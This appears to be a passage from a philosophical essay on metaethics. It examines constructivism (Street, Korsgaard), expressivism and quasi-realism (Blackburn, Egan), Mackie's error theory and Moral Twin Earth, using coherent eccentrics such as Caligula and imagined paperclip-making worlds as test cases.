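Judgements can also conflict because of facts that a person does not know. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout on Street's theory, discusses Beth, who judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long, healthy life. The chili contains peanuts, to which she is fatally allergic. Street thinks the deeper judgement takes priority. A judgement is deeper the more strongly Beth holds it and the more central it is to everything else she thinks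 she has reason to do. Almost all of Beth's plans depend on her staying alive, and very few depend on this lunch, so she has conclusive reason not to eat the chili.

Street says she is only describing what it is to value something, without assuming anything about what is valuable. The handout contains a good objection to this. If Ann judges that Ben has conclusive reason to get to Rome, then by Ann's lights Ben has a reason to catch a plane. It doesn't follow that Ben has one, because Ann may be wrong about Ben. So when Ann makes the same judgement about herself, we need a further assumption to conclude that she really has a reason. Street's rule about depth also needs an assumption, namely that a person's deepest values are the ones that represent her standpoint. These assumptions are plausible, but they are claims about reasons that a realist can reject, so constructivism doesn't follow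 from the concept of valuing alone.

The theory also needs facts about what follows from a valuer's standpoint. Sankaran, drawing on an objection by Dale Dorsey, describes the difficulty. Suppose a paperclip-maker wonders whether her values commit her to making staples. If her own opinion settles the matter, she can't be mistaken about it. If something independent of every standpoint settles it, Street's theory relies on the kind of truth she wanted to do without. Sankaran proposes that the community in which a person deliberates determines the content of her judgements. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) offers an account of "ought" on which our practical commitments make "ought" claims true. On Sankaran's proposal, a single maker could be wrong about staples because her neighbours don't count them, but it is harder to see how all the makers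 could be wrong together.

### Coherent eccentrics

The usual test of such a theory is a being whose values are appalling or absurd but fit together perfectly. The best-known example is Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. In Cogito's *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit describes him as caring equally about his whole future, except for what happens to him on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. Given a choice between mild pain on a Monday or Wednesday and great agony on a Tuesday, he chooses the agony. Parfit thinks this is quite irrational, because the man has a reason not to prefer the agony, which is that it will be much worse, and no reason to prefer it just because it will come on a Tuesday. The rest of us put off ordeals even when we know that the delay will make them worse, and Parfit thinks the man's attitude is only more obviously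 arbitrary than ours.

Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a critical blog post, she argues that the story can be filled in two ways. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he minds the agony as much as anyone would. His earlier self then has to plot against his Tuesday self, who will try to cancel the operation. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. That would be sad, but neither agent would have to be reasoning badly.

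Or perhaps he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that he evolved with a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a monk walking on hot coals. When we picture this in detail, he no longer seems irrational, because he isn't really suffering on Tuesdays.

The blogger answers that Indy's case is different from Parfit's. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. So his preference depends on a difference in the experience, not on which day it is. To test Parfit's case, we should offer Indy a machine that will cause either intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering just because it fell on a Tuesday.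 If he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit said.

This is a strong reply, and it shows how much a constructivist has to accept. Suppose a man really does choose the machine on Tuesday. Once inside, he believes it is Wednesday and judges that he has every reason to make the agony stop. But he is wrong about the day, and his deepest judgements give Tuesday's agony no weight. On Street's theory, he is therefore mistaken about his own reasons, like the woman who doesn't know about the plane. The theory implies that he has no reason to stop the pain, which few people would want to tell him.

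Allan Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999) gives a crueller example, the ideally coherent Caligula, who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun and has no values that count against it. Street accepts that he has reason to do it. She thinks much of our resistance comes from not imagining him in enough detail. We picture a Roman emperor who had a childhood, wants admiration and fears death. A man like that almost certainly has values that imply he should stop, even if he denies it. The coherent Caligula has no such values and no sympathy at all, which makes him more like an intelligent predator from another planet than a human being. He is frightening, but it is less obvious that he has misunderstood anything.

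A commenter on exapologist's post *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* reports another part of Street's reply, which is to separate our intuitions about *moral* reasons from the question of what someone has reason to do overall. We may be certain that Caligula's behaviour is immoral without being certain that he has a reason to give it up. The commenter wonders whether a constructivist should then say that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes and that only truths about reasons do. On that view, the paperclip world could be morally bad whatever its inhabitants thought, and they might still have no reason to care.

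Street also uses these characters against realism. Suppose there is an independent truth about value and Caligula has missed it. He is as coherent as anyone could be, and so are a man who lives to count blades of grass and another who lives to clasp his hands. They have all missed the truth by reasoning carefully from the values they happened to start with, so Street thinks we have probably missed it too, like people holding one ticket each in a huge lottery. *moral lottery* (2011), a reply on the blog that criticised Street's account of Indy, accepts that each lottery ticket deserves the same odds, because we know how lotteries work, but denies that each system of values does. That seems right as far as it goes, since a realist who finds cruelty less likely to be valuable than kindness need not pretend otherwise. But Caligula would set the odds differently, and Street's point was that nothing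 in Caligula's reasoning would alert him to a mistake.

### The coherent paperclip-maker

An inhabitant of the contented world is a much milder case than Caligula. Suppose that all her judgements about reasons support one another and that the deepest of them concern paperclips. She can still be wrong about a great deal, for example if she overlooks a reason to save iron for her grandchildren's paperclips or to learn the chemistry of rust. But if Street is right, she is not wrong to want paperclips above all, because nothing in her standpoint counts against it and no other standpoint has authority over hers.

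Constructivism can correct nearly every paperclip enthusiast we are likely to meet. A man alive today who claimed to live for paperclips would probably also love somebody and hate being lied to, and he would probably soon get bored. His other judgements would outweigh that claim. Even the members of Carlsmith's sect are kind, honest and law-abiding, and their kindness may imply that they should leave more of the galaxy to people who would enjoy it. But constructivism cannot correct an enthusiast whose values are coherent, and that is the case that matters for deciding whether the theory is true.

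The first question about the machines in the empty world is whether they have a standpoint at all. A thermostat turns the heating on without judging that it has a reason to. If the machines are only complicated thermostats, nothing in their world gives anyone a reason for anything, and anything bad about that world must follow from the values of people outside it. If a machine can judge that it has a reason to bend wire, even though it feels nothing, it is another coherent maker and has the reasons its judgements imply.

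Our reshaped descendants are a harder case, because the answer depends on which of their old values, if any, survived the change. Suppose they still think that a person should know how she came by her convictions, but have never examined how they came by their own. Then they have a reason to look, and what they find may give them reasons to doubt those convictions. But a thorough enough change would remove that value too. The descendants would then be as coherent as the makers in the contented world and, like them, would have reason to make paperclips.

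Exapologist suggests tying reasons to the basic judgements that evolution has given a whole species, with some allowance for individual variation. On that view, an isolated eccentric might be mistaken. But it doesn't settle the case of our descendants, because we would again have to choose between a fixed reading, which uses the judgements our species has now, and a flexible one, which uses those it would have after the change.

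None of this prevents us from condemning a paperclip future. If we value music and friendship, we have a reason to prefer a world that contains them, and that reason doesn't weaken when we learn that makers have a reason to prefer theirs. We may teach our children to sing, refuse to build machines that would turn the stars into wire, and try to settle distant places before the makers do. If we care about people who are unlike us, we may also have a reason to treat the makers decently. Knowing that our values are contingent doesn't oblige us to be less committed to them. A woman may know that she would have loved different children if she had married someone else, but this gives her no reason to love her own children less.

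We cannot truthfully tell a coherent maker that she herself has a reason to stop. If she had overlooked something in her own values, we could show her that. Otherwise we would have to bargain with her or, in Caligula's case, lock him up. Most of us would lock him up without first asking whether he had made an error in reasoning, which suggests that accepting Street's conclusion would change what we do less than it seems to. It would have more effect on how we understand what we are doing, since people who resist a tyrant usually think that he, too, ought to see that he should stop.

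### Korsgaard's attempt to bind every agent

Kantian constructivists hope to recover that thought without returning to realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls theirs the most ambitious form of constructivism, because it bases moral reasons on the nature of rational agency and so takes them to hold for all rational beings. Street thinks that nothing substantive follows from valuing as such and that everything depends on which values a creature starts with. Christine Korsgaard, by contrast, thinks that anyone who values anything is already committed to morality.

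In the lectures that Gibbard was discussing, Korsgaard imagines a lawyer whose rich client has left his money to medical research. Going through his papers, the lawyer finds a later and perfectly valid will that leaves it all to a worthless nephew, who will spend it on beer and comic books. She disapproves of suppressing wills. But she believes that she disapproves only because such acts usually do harm, and this one would do good. So she asks whether her disapproval is really a reason. Korsgaard's point is that the lawyer cannot stop there. If she can question her disapproval, she can question her wish to be useful too. Human beings can step back from any impulse in this way, whereas other animals, Korsgaard thinks, simply act on what they want. We need something that can end the questioning, and she argues that our own agency does. In outline:

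1. A being that can step back from its impulses needs a reason before it can act on one of them.
2. To act for a reason is to treat one's end as worth pursuing.
3. No end has worth independently of valuers. An end becomes worth pursuing because someone chooses it on reflection.
4. Anyone who treats her ends as worth pursuing must therefore value what gives them their worth, which is her own capacity to choose ends for reasons. This is her agency, or what Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity.
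5. Reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If my agency gives me reasons, it gives them to you as well, and yours gives them to me.
6. So anyone who acts for reasons must value agency in others, and may not treat them as mere tools or raw material.

This argument applies only to a paperclip-maker that reflects on its goal. A machine that never does so is like Korsgaard's other animals in this respect. The people of the contented world presumably do reflect. If the argument is sound, a maker who wonders whether to spend her life on paperclips and decides that she should commits herself by that decision to valuing agency, including ours. She could not turn us into wire without violating a value she cannot give up.

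That would be a remarkable result, but it would not make the contented world bad. Its people kill nobody and can respect one another while making paperclips. By step 3, paperclips are worth making because these people choose them on reflection. Korsgaard's argument limits what paperclip makers may do to other agents, but it gives almost no reason to object to a universe of paperclips in which every agent is willing. It gives more reason to object to the reshaped world, if somebody produced that world by treating people's capacity to choose as an obstacle.

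Critics question step 4's inference that the source of an end's worth must itself be worth something. A king can make a man a knight without being a knight, and it isn't obvious why choosing should be different. Critics also object that a maker might value her agency, like her pliers, only because it produces paperclips. She would then be willing to trade it for a machine that bent wire faster.

Caligula rejects step 5. He can grant that his agency matters enormously to him and that yours matters in the same way to you, and still ask why yours should matter to *him*. Korsgaard's answer draws on Wittgenstein's argument that no one could have a language that only he could understand. She thinks that, similarly, no reason could have force for only one person. But Caligula can understand your reasons, and may even need to, since a torturer has to know what his victims want to avoid. He can understand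 that you have a reason to escape without having a reason to let you go, and the comparison with language establishes only that he can understand it. Alan Gewirth had earlier argued from agency to morality without needing public reasons, and one of his defenders considers Korsgaard's appeal to Wittgenstein misdirected and unnecessary.

Enoch's *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) contains an objection that would apply even if every step of the argument were correct. Suppose that valuing agency really is part of being an agent, as trying to checkmate is part of playing chess. Someone who moves the pieces to make a pretty pattern isn't playing chess at all, and if we point this out, he can say that he never wanted to. Enoch imagines a similar reply from a *shmagent*, which is just like an agent except that it lacks whatever aim or commitment makes something an agent. If we tell it that it isn't really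 acting, it can ask why it should care.

A maker would have good reason to ask this. She wants there to be paperclips, and their number doesn't depend on whether the process that produces them counts as "action" in a philosopher's sense. A shmagent that chose suitable means and corrected its mistakes would make just as many.

The usual reply is that nobody can quit being an agent the way a player can quit a game of chess. Anyone who asks why they should be an agent is already looking for a reason, which is what agents do. David Velleman has a theory of this general kind. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, describes its strategy as Kantian because it aims to explain the objectivity of morality without positing a reality that moral judgements describe. Velleman holds that every reason rests on motives the person already has, so he hopes that some motives are part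 of agency itself and therefore shared by every agent.

Enoch is not convinced that being unable to leave a game gives anyone a reason to play it well. A man whose captors make him play chess every day for the rest of his life may still have no reason to care about winning. The reply does show that it is odd to demand a reason while denying that one is the sort of being that needs reasons. But that is a problem for a philosopher who demands a reason, not for a maker who keeps making paperclips and never asks for one.

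Philosophers also disagree about how close the two versions of constructivism are. Street says that she and Korsgaard share a basic account of reasons and differ only about how much follows from every standpoint. *Applications in Metaethics* calls this an inaccurate reading of Korsgaard, but *Kantian Constructivism and the Sources of Normativity* (2022) partly defends Street's description of the view and completes it with material from Korsgaard.

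### Standpoints that do not hold together

The coherent eccentrics trouble constructivists because their standpoints give them too many reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* raises the opposite problem, that a standpoint may give too few. Suppose you judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. You then judge that you ought, all things considered, to choose the soup over the salad, and also that you ought, all things considered, to choose the salad over the soup. You make both judgements, or try to, rather than wavering between them, and you know that you can't have both dishes.

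Street holds that contradictory judgements made in full awareness are not really judgements. An example is the woman who judges that she must get to Rome but sees no reason to take the only plane. So neither of your judgements about the soup and the salad counts, and neither gives you a reason. Her rule about depth doesn't help, because you hold both weakly and neither is connected to anything you care about much. It seems to follow that you have no reason to choose either dish, although both are tasty and cheap and you are hungry. Most people would say that you have some reason to choose each and are merely confused about how the reasons compare.

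Street could try to derive these reasons from your judgement that you ought to have lunch, which is coherent. Her principle is that someone who ought to reach an end has a reason to take any *necessary* means to it. Soup is not necessary for lunch, since salad would do, so the principle gives you a reason to have soup-or-salad but no reason to have the soup. If she extended the principle to every *sufficient* means, you would have a reason to have the soup, but also reasons to do many stranger things. Dying would also end your hunger pangs, and hardly anyone thinks hunger is even a slight reason to die. Under the extended principle, a person who firmly judged that she had no such reason would have one anyway, so a trivial implication of wanting lunch would override one of her deepest convictions.

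Even if such open contradictions are rare, Street can hardly dismiss them for that reason, since she asks us to take seriously a man who doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays. The problem probably affects Korsgaard too. She thinks that acts of will create reasons, where Street thinks that judgements do, but she also requires an act of will to be coherent, so an incoherent one would presumably create no reasons.

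People whose values are changing are the most likely to be in this condition. Loving both music and paperclips does not by itself put the woman in it. The two compete for her children's time, but she can have a reason to encourage each without contradiction. Feldman and Hazlett argue in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that this kind of ambivalence, which they understand as unresolved inconsistent desire, can be appropriate. If one of her loves lies deeper, Street's theory also implies that she has more reason to favour it. But if her values are changing, paperclips may move towards the centre of her standpoint as music moves away from it, and at some point she will have more reason to favour paperclips. Around that point, an influence as small as a song on the radio could decide what she has most reason to do.

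She may have a reason to resist such pushes. *The Politics of the Self* treats stability in our desires and commitments as an important good for us, though not for every imaginable creature. If she cares about keeping faith with what she loved when she was young, or about not undoing this year what she worked for last year, then she has a reason from her own standpoint to slow the change. This is the best argument a constructivist can offer someone in her position, but it works only as long as she still cares about stability, and that value can change like any other.

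Suppose that the change now confuses her. She judges that, all things considered, she ought to raise her children on music, but she also judges, equally deeply, that all things considered she ought to raise them on paperclips. If the indeterminacy objection is right, these judgements cancel each other and give her no reason to choose either upbringing. She may still coherently judge that children ought to grow up loving *something*. That gives her a reason to choose one of the two, which leaves her where she was in the café. Someone who wanted to replace a people's values could exploit this without persuading them that paperclips were better than music. He could begin by getting them to believe firmly both that they must keep their music and that they must give it up. While the confusion lasted, those convictions would give them no reason to stop him.

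## Expressivism and error theory

Realists, subjectivists and constructivists all try to say what makes it true that a paperclip world is bad. Expressivists begin by asking what a person is doing when she calls it bad, and answer that she is expressing disapproval rather than reporting it. A football fan who boos the referee shows that he is unhappy without making a statement about himself. Similarly, a person who calls the paperclip world bad is opposing it, and she would be changing the subject if she described her own psychology.

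*Quasi-quasi-realism* (1990) endorses a complaint by Simon Blackburn, a leading expressivist, that philosophers often miss the difference between expressing an attitude and having a belief about attitudes. The difference affects how we would find out whether the reshaped world is bad. An opinion poll could confirm the judgement if it were a belief about attitudes. But if it expresses an attitude, a poll is irrelevant, and we have to look at how people live in that world and decide whether to be for it or against it.

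### How expressivists can speak of truth

Ayer thought moral sentences are neither true nor false. But people often say things like "It's true that slavery is wrong, and it was true before anyone noticed." In 1984 Blackburn began a project he called *quasi-realism*, which aims to show that expressivists can say such things sincerely and without making a mistake.

Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, explains that quasi-realism starts from the idea that calling a judgement true is no different from making it. So "It is true that stealing is wrong" and "It is a fact that stealing is wrong" express the same disapproval as "Stealing is wrong". If a belief is simply a judgement that can be true or false, moral judgements are also beliefs. An expressivist can therefore say it is a fact that the reshaped world is bad without positing anything beyond that world and her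 own opposition to it.

She now sounds very much like a realist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, the difference is that quasi-realists deny that moral facts explain anything. But this doesn't distinguish them from Enoch, a realist who allows for values that explain nothing. Quasi-realists and realists differ more clearly over whether we could be hopelessly mistaken.

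### "If we came to approve of it, it would be good"

Expressivism still seems to make the reshaped world's badness depend on our attitudes. If calling it bad only expresses disapproval, then once everybody approved of paperclips, apparently nothing would be left to make it bad. Blackburn thinks this argument confuses what people condemn with what is bad. On his view, if our descendants lose their love of music, they will stop condemning a world without it, but such a world will not therefore stop being bad. He compares obligations to debts, which do not shrink when the debtor stops caring about them.

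On Blackburn's view, "If we came to approve of a world of paperclips, it would be good" is a moral claim. Anyone who accepts it endorses valuing things merely because we approve of them, and we can reject that attitude. Berker's *Quasi-Dependence* (2020) quotes Blackburn's slogan: "Talk of dependency is moral talk or nothing."

In *Free Thinking for Expressivists*, Sinclair (2008) takes the state of mind that a conditional expresses to be a commitment to accept its second half if one comes to accept its first. Someone who says "If it rains, it pours" commits herself to believing that it is pouring once she learns that it is raining. Likewise, saying "If we approve of paperclips, they are good" commits the speaker to standing by her approval once she notices that she has it, and someone who rejects the sentence refuses that commitment.

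Sinclair thinks people make or refuse it because of what they think of different *moral sensibilities*, sets of tendencies to form attitudes in response to what one believes and perceives. We might want people's attitudes to respond to things like pain and loneliness, or we might be content for them to respond to the attitudes themselves. In the second case, the ruler who taught a generation to love dead rivers would have given that generation all the justification it needed.

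Blackburn's own example is a society whose members neglect their children and congratulate one another for it. He thinks this is at least as bad as neglect that people are ashamed of, because the children's unmet needs make it bad and the congratulations do nothing to meet them. But he allows that right and wrong in matters of manners can depend on local custom. In some society it might be an insult to return a present with a present, and doing so there would be wrong even though it is polite here.

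Expressivists as such don't have to say whether loving paperclips is more like neglecting children or more like following a local custom. A critic who disapproves of the reshaped world because nobody in it has friends will say that the inhabitants' approval doesn't supply the friends. A liberal who thinks that people should live as they please may say that their approval makes all the difference. Blackburn would regard this as a moral disagreement, and nothing in his theory settles it in the critic's favour. (The empty world causes no special trouble, since we can be against a world that has nobody in it.)

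Nick Zangwill objects that the independence of value from opinion can't be one moral view among others, because someone who thought that calling an act wrong made it wrong would not understand the word "wrong." Sinclair agrees, but thinks expressivists can explain why. He imagines Freddy, who uses "blad" to express disapproval and thinks he always applies it correctly. If someone asks why kicking dogs is blad, Freddy might say that he thinks it is, or that he disapproves of it, and neither answer gives anyone else a reason to disapprove. Sinclair thinks moral language serves to help people coordinate their attitudes and actions. "Blad" can't do this, so it isn't a moral word. If he is right, the people of the reshaped world must praise paperclips for something other than their popularity, perhaps their strength or shine.

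Berker argues that quasi-realists need a separate account of "because". Blackburn treats "This is wrong because we disapprove of it" as equivalent to "If we didn't disapprove of it, it wouldn't be wrong." But a conditional like this can be true when the matching "because" claim is false. Suppose that morality requires an act exactly when the act maximises happiness. Then if morality did not require an act, the act would not maximise happiness, but no act maximises happiness *because* morality requires it.

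Berker proposes an expressivist account of "because" in moral claims, modeled on the "because" in "She dislikes him because he's an inveterate liar", which gives the basis of her attitude. Roughly, someone who says that the reshaped world is bad because it is friendless would be expressing disapproval based on its friendlessness. Berker sees a problem for this proposal, but it fits what Blackburn wants to say, because a person who bases her disapproval on the lack of friends is not basing it on the fact that she disapproves.

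### The difference from the fixed reading

Subjectivists who adopt the fixed reading also say that the reshaped world is bad whatever its inhabitants think, but they explain its badness differently. A subjectivist may say that the world is bad because of its loneliness, but if asked why loneliness is bad, she will say that we, as we actually are, would disvalue it. The expressivist doesn't have to give this further explanation. Her attitude explains why she *calls* the world bad, but she doesn't claim that it makes the world bad.

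Christopher Peacocke argued that quasi-realists still make value depend on minds. He asked whether a moral claim remains true when we vary both the people who judge and the world they judge. If we judge every world ourselves, we get something like the fixed reading. If the people of each world judge their own, we get something like the flexible reading, and Peacocke thought the quasi-realist would have to say that inflicting avoidable pain is not wrong where people don't object to it. Blackburn replied that this exercise shows only what various people would think. The people of the reshaped world would judge it good, just as some people judged the Iraq war to be justified, but it doesn't follow that either group was right. He also readily distanced himself from philosophers who protect their theories by inserting "actually".

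The two views also differ on whether the inhabitants' praise of their world is true. On the fixed reading it is, but an expressivist who condemns that world will call their praise false, because calling it true would amount to praising the world too.

*Quasi‐realism and Relativism* raises a doubt about Blackburn's view. If an ethic reflects its holders' desires and feelings, it seems that people with different desires could have a different ethic, which might be just as legitimate. If no such variation is possible, the claim that an ethic reflects desires and feelings seems empty. Blackburn can answer that desires and feelings explain which ethic people have, but that whether that ethic is legitimate is a further, moral question.

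### Egan's objection

If Ann can call other people wrong, she should be able to suspect that she is wrong herself. Blackburn explains such suspicions through the qualities Ann admires, such as being informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent. She knows that people who lack these qualities form bad opinions, and it would be smug to assume that she has them all in full. When she thinks she might be wrong about eating meat, she is thinking that she might change her mind if she improved in these qualities.

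Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007) that this works for ordinary mistakes but not for the deepest ones. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A judgement is *stable* if it would survive every change that the person who holds it would regard as an improvement.
2. Other people's stable judgements can be false. The coherent Caligula approves of torture, and no change that he would count as an improvement would lead him to stop. Egan calls this *fundamental* error.
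3. On Blackburn's account, for Ann to be mistaken is for some improvement to be able to change her mind.
4. So for Ann to be fundamentally mistaken, her judgement would have to survive every improvement and also fail to survive one, which is impossible.
5. Ann therefore knows, before examining any of her judgements, that she is free of a kind of error to which Caligula is open.
6. But no one has a guarantee of that kind that other people lack.

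Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused two claims. Blackburn accepts that a judgement of Ann's is true if no actual improvement would undermine it, but denies that it must be true if no change she could recognise as an improvement would undermine it, since she might be too vain or too dull to recognise an improvement. Sebastian Köhler objected that Blackburn had not said what Ann would be thinking if she thought "I might be stably mistaken." For an expressivist, to regard a change as an improvement is to approve of it, so Ann would apparently have to think both that her judgement would survive all the changes she approves of and that it might not.

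Michael Ridge pointed out that these thoughts are compatible. Ann can believe that the sun will rise tomorrow and admit that it might not. She contradicts herself only if she is *certain* that her judgement is stable, and anyone that confident is already smug, whatever their metaethics. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice in how people conduct moral conversations, and argues that a quasi-realist can show as much humility as she expects from those who disagree with her.

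Bex-Priestley thinks Egan's point survives these replies. Ann can ask what would follow if one of her judgements were stable without being certain that any of them is. As an expressivist, she cannot coherently think that a judgement of hers could be both stable and false, so she has to accept that if it is stable, it is true. No realist would accept this, since Ann might never discover facts that don't depend on her, however much she improved.

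Bex-Priestley concludes that quasi-realists can't say everything realists say, but he remains an expressivist and welcomes the result. Ann can still doubt each of her judgements, as long as she thinks she could correct any mistakes. Unlike a realist, she doesn't have to answer a sceptic who suggests that she might be permanently cut off from moral truth. To answer the sceptic, a realist has to explain why Caligula's faculties are faulty rather than ours.

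### People whose approval of paperclips is stable

Suppose the people of the reshaped world have thought hard about paperclips, and no change they would count as an improvement would alter their view. An expressivist could say that they are merely different from us, not mistaken, which makes moral truth relative. Or she could hope that such people are impossible, because everyone would eventually reach the same view through changes they accept. But Bex-Priestley thinks that a Caligula with views this stable is possible and wrong, and an expressivist who condemns the reshaped world will probably want to say the same about its inhabitants. She must then add that she, unlike them, could not be wrong in this stable way. If the inhabitants are expressivists, they must say the same about themselves, and neither side can use this claim to persuade the other.

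Blackburn says that coarse and brutal people are rotten judges of value, which gives him a reason to ignore Caligula's verdicts. But the lovers of paperclips might be gentle, well informed, imaginative and coherent. Blackburn says these qualities make for good opinions, so an expressivist who admires such qualities has less excuse for ignoring what these people think. She can insist that anyone who prefers paperclips to friendship must lack some kind of sensitivity, but she would then be using their preference as evidence that they are bad judges.

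Ann's guarantee also doesn't extend to her future self. Bex-Priestley says he would have to check his own past and future selves for signs of Caligula, just as he would check a stranger. If someone offers Ann a pill that would give her a stable love of paperclips, she can refuse it on the grounds that it would leave her stably mistaken.

A gradual change is harder to deal with. Bex-Priestley, following Ridge, counts a judgement as stable only if it would survive any series of changes that the person endorses *when each one happens*. Suppose Ann studies metallurgy, then comes to admire fine wire, then starts to find concerts a distraction, and each step seems an improvement when she takes it. If these changes would end her judgement against paperclips, that judgement is already unstable, and she has some reason to suspect that it is false. She can resist this conclusion by denying now that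 the later steps would be improvements, but she would need a moral argument for that.

### Mackie's error theory

J. L. Mackie started from a similar picture of the mind in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). According to Brighouse in *Blackburn's Projectivism*, Mackie agreed with Hume that people who make value judgements project their attitudes onto the world. But he thought they also claim to describe values that exist in the world and would bind us whatever we wanted. He held that no such values exist. He meant this to cover aesthetic as well as moral value, so it applies to the complaint that a universe of paperclips contains nothing worth having.

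Mackie gave two main arguments. The first starts from moral disagreement. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The same explanation would fit the reshaped world, where people presumably admire paperclips because they grew up making them. The second is the *argument from queerness*. An objective value would have to be unlike anything else we know of, because merely recognising it would give a person a reason to act. We would also need a special faculty to detect it. Realists like Enoch accept that values are unlike other things but deny that this counts decisively against them. Blackburn denies that calling something wrong involves claiming that anything so strange exists.

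An error theorist who says that the paperclip world is not bad, and that creating it is not wrong, also denies that the world is good and that creating it is permissible. Similarly, someone who rejects astrology denies that Friday is an unlucky day for a wedding without implying that it is a lucky one. The error theorist also denies that the world's inhabitants have a right to their way of life and that we ought to tolerate them. Critics reply that "not wrong" simply means "permissible", so she is committed to a moral claim after all. She can answer that this assumes a moral standard that either forbids or permits each act, and that there is no such standard.

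### Whether there would be any reason to mind

Some people conclude that if nothing is bad, there is no reason to mind what happens. In an essay on how belief in realism can lead to despair, Carlsmith uses a robot to show what kind of mind would have to draw this conclusion. Its designers built it to rank possible futures by a formula, which it assumes is in an envelope inside a platinum chest buried in Mount Everest. The robot then finds growing evidence that there is no envelope. It doesn't fall back on its own desires, since it has only ever used them as clues to the formula. It might break down, or it might decide that its choices make no difference without the envelope and go on acting as though the envelope existed, looking for funds to search ever less likely places.

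Carlsmith has met philosophers who behave like this about values. They think it quite likely that nothing matters, but ignore the possibility because nothing they did would matter in that case. He doesn't think the robot is confused, but he doubts that most of us resemble it. He imagines learning for certain that there are no facts about value beyond the natural world, and then coming across a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. He would still want to free it. He would also still have a preference between a universe of bare rock and one full of joy and creativity.

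We can apply the same test to the paperclip worlds. A woman who has accepted that there are no non-natural facts may still want her grandchildren to have friends and music. Her wish was about her grandchildren, and she has learned nothing new about them. Carlsmith admits that this is evidence about psychology and that others may react differently. The test also involves giving up only non-natural facts, and Mackie asks us to give up more. Carlsmith thinks that similar but more complicated arguments apply if all claims about reasons and value are baseless.

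The inference is also self-defeating. If no reasons exist, we have no reason to mind a paperclip future, but we have no reason to stop minding either. Anyone who says we *should* therefore stop caring is making the kind of value judgement they claim to reject.

Realists will say that this leaves our caring arbitrary. If nothing counts in favour of freeing the deer, then a man who frees it and a man who stays to watch it struggle are each doing what they happen to want, and the kinder man cannot say that his desire is more appropriate. He would go on acting kindly, but that is no comfort, because people can keep up a habit after it has lost its point.

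This is a better objection to error theorists than to expressivists. An expressivist can say that the deer's pain counts in favour of freeing it, and that the man who watches is ignoring a reason. In saying so she expresses approval of people who respond to pain, and the realist will complain that this is just one more attitude. But the attitude isn't arbitrary like a coin toss, since she can point to the pain and explain what it is like. An error theorist can describe the same pain and be moved by it, but she can't say that it gives anyone a reason to do anything.

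Error theorists have more trouble when a person's desires conflict. Nobody in Carlsmith's example wants the deer to stay in the wire, so noticing what one wants is enough to decide what to do. The woman who loves both music and paperclips already knows that she wants both. If she asks which deserves more of her children's time, Mackie would have to tell her that neither deserves anything, and that she can only find out which she cares about more.

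## Whether people with different standards really disagree

We say that the contented world is bad, and its inhabitants say that it isn't. If both sides mean the same thing by "bad", one of them must be wrong. But if they mean different things, both may be right about the paperclips. Similarly, an American who says that footballers wear helmets and an Englishman who says they don't only seem to disagree, and their argument ends when somebody points out that they mean different games.

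Some of the views discussed so far, including the fixed reading of subjectivism, lead to this result, which many people find hard to accept. When they condemn a universe of paperclips, they think they are rejecting what its admirers believe, and they would be surprised to learn that the admirers could agree with everything they said. Philosophers have turned this reaction into a test for theories of value.

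### Moral Twin Earth

The test is a variation on a story by Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. Visitors from Earth who discovered this would conclude that "water" means something else there, not that the inhabitants disagree with people on Earth.

Some naturalist realists explain moral words much as they explain "water". Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, call this approach "new wave moral semantics" and find it, sometimes only implicitly, in the work of Brink, Boyd and Railton. On Boyd's version, a moral word refers to the natural property that causally regulates its use, roughly the property that leads people, over time, to apply the word as they do. The blog post *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives an example. If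 the property of maximising happiness regulates our practice of praising actions, then "right" refers to that property.

Horgan and Timmons's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a moral word refers to whatever natural property causally regulates its use.
2. Suppose that on Earth the property that regulates "right" is maximising happiness.
3. Now imagine Moral Twin Earth. People there use "right" as we do, to decide how to act, to praise and blame one another, and to bring up their children. But what regulates their use of it is conformity to certain duties, such as keeping promises, whatever the effect on happiness.
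4. It follows from the first step that "right" refers to one property on Earth and to another on Moral Twin Earth. If an Earthling says that it is right to break a certain promise and a Twin says that it isn't, both may be speaking truly, and they contradict each other no more than people who use "water" for different liquids.
5. But the Earthling and the Twin do seem to disagree. If an interpreter told them that they were merely using different words, they would probably go on arguing about the promise.
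6. So the theory of reference in the first step is wrong about moral words.

The "one easy step" in the title is accepting that theory of reference. A realist who accepts the theory has to say that a moral claim can be true when one community makes it and false when another does, which is what she meant to deny.

The thought experiment threatens naturalists most. Freiman (2014), in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, says that it threatens the very possibility of naturalist moral realism. Naturalists hold that the natural facts entail the moral ones, so if two worlds are alike in all the relevant natural facts, the same things must be right in both. If the argument succeeds, any naturalist theory that gives moral words a sufficiently definite reference will contradict this by implying that breaking the same promise, with the same results, is right in one world and wrong in the other. The problem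 also affects theories that aren't causal. Frank Jackson, for example, thinks that moral words get their reference from the body of moral opinion that people share, and this could differ between two communities.

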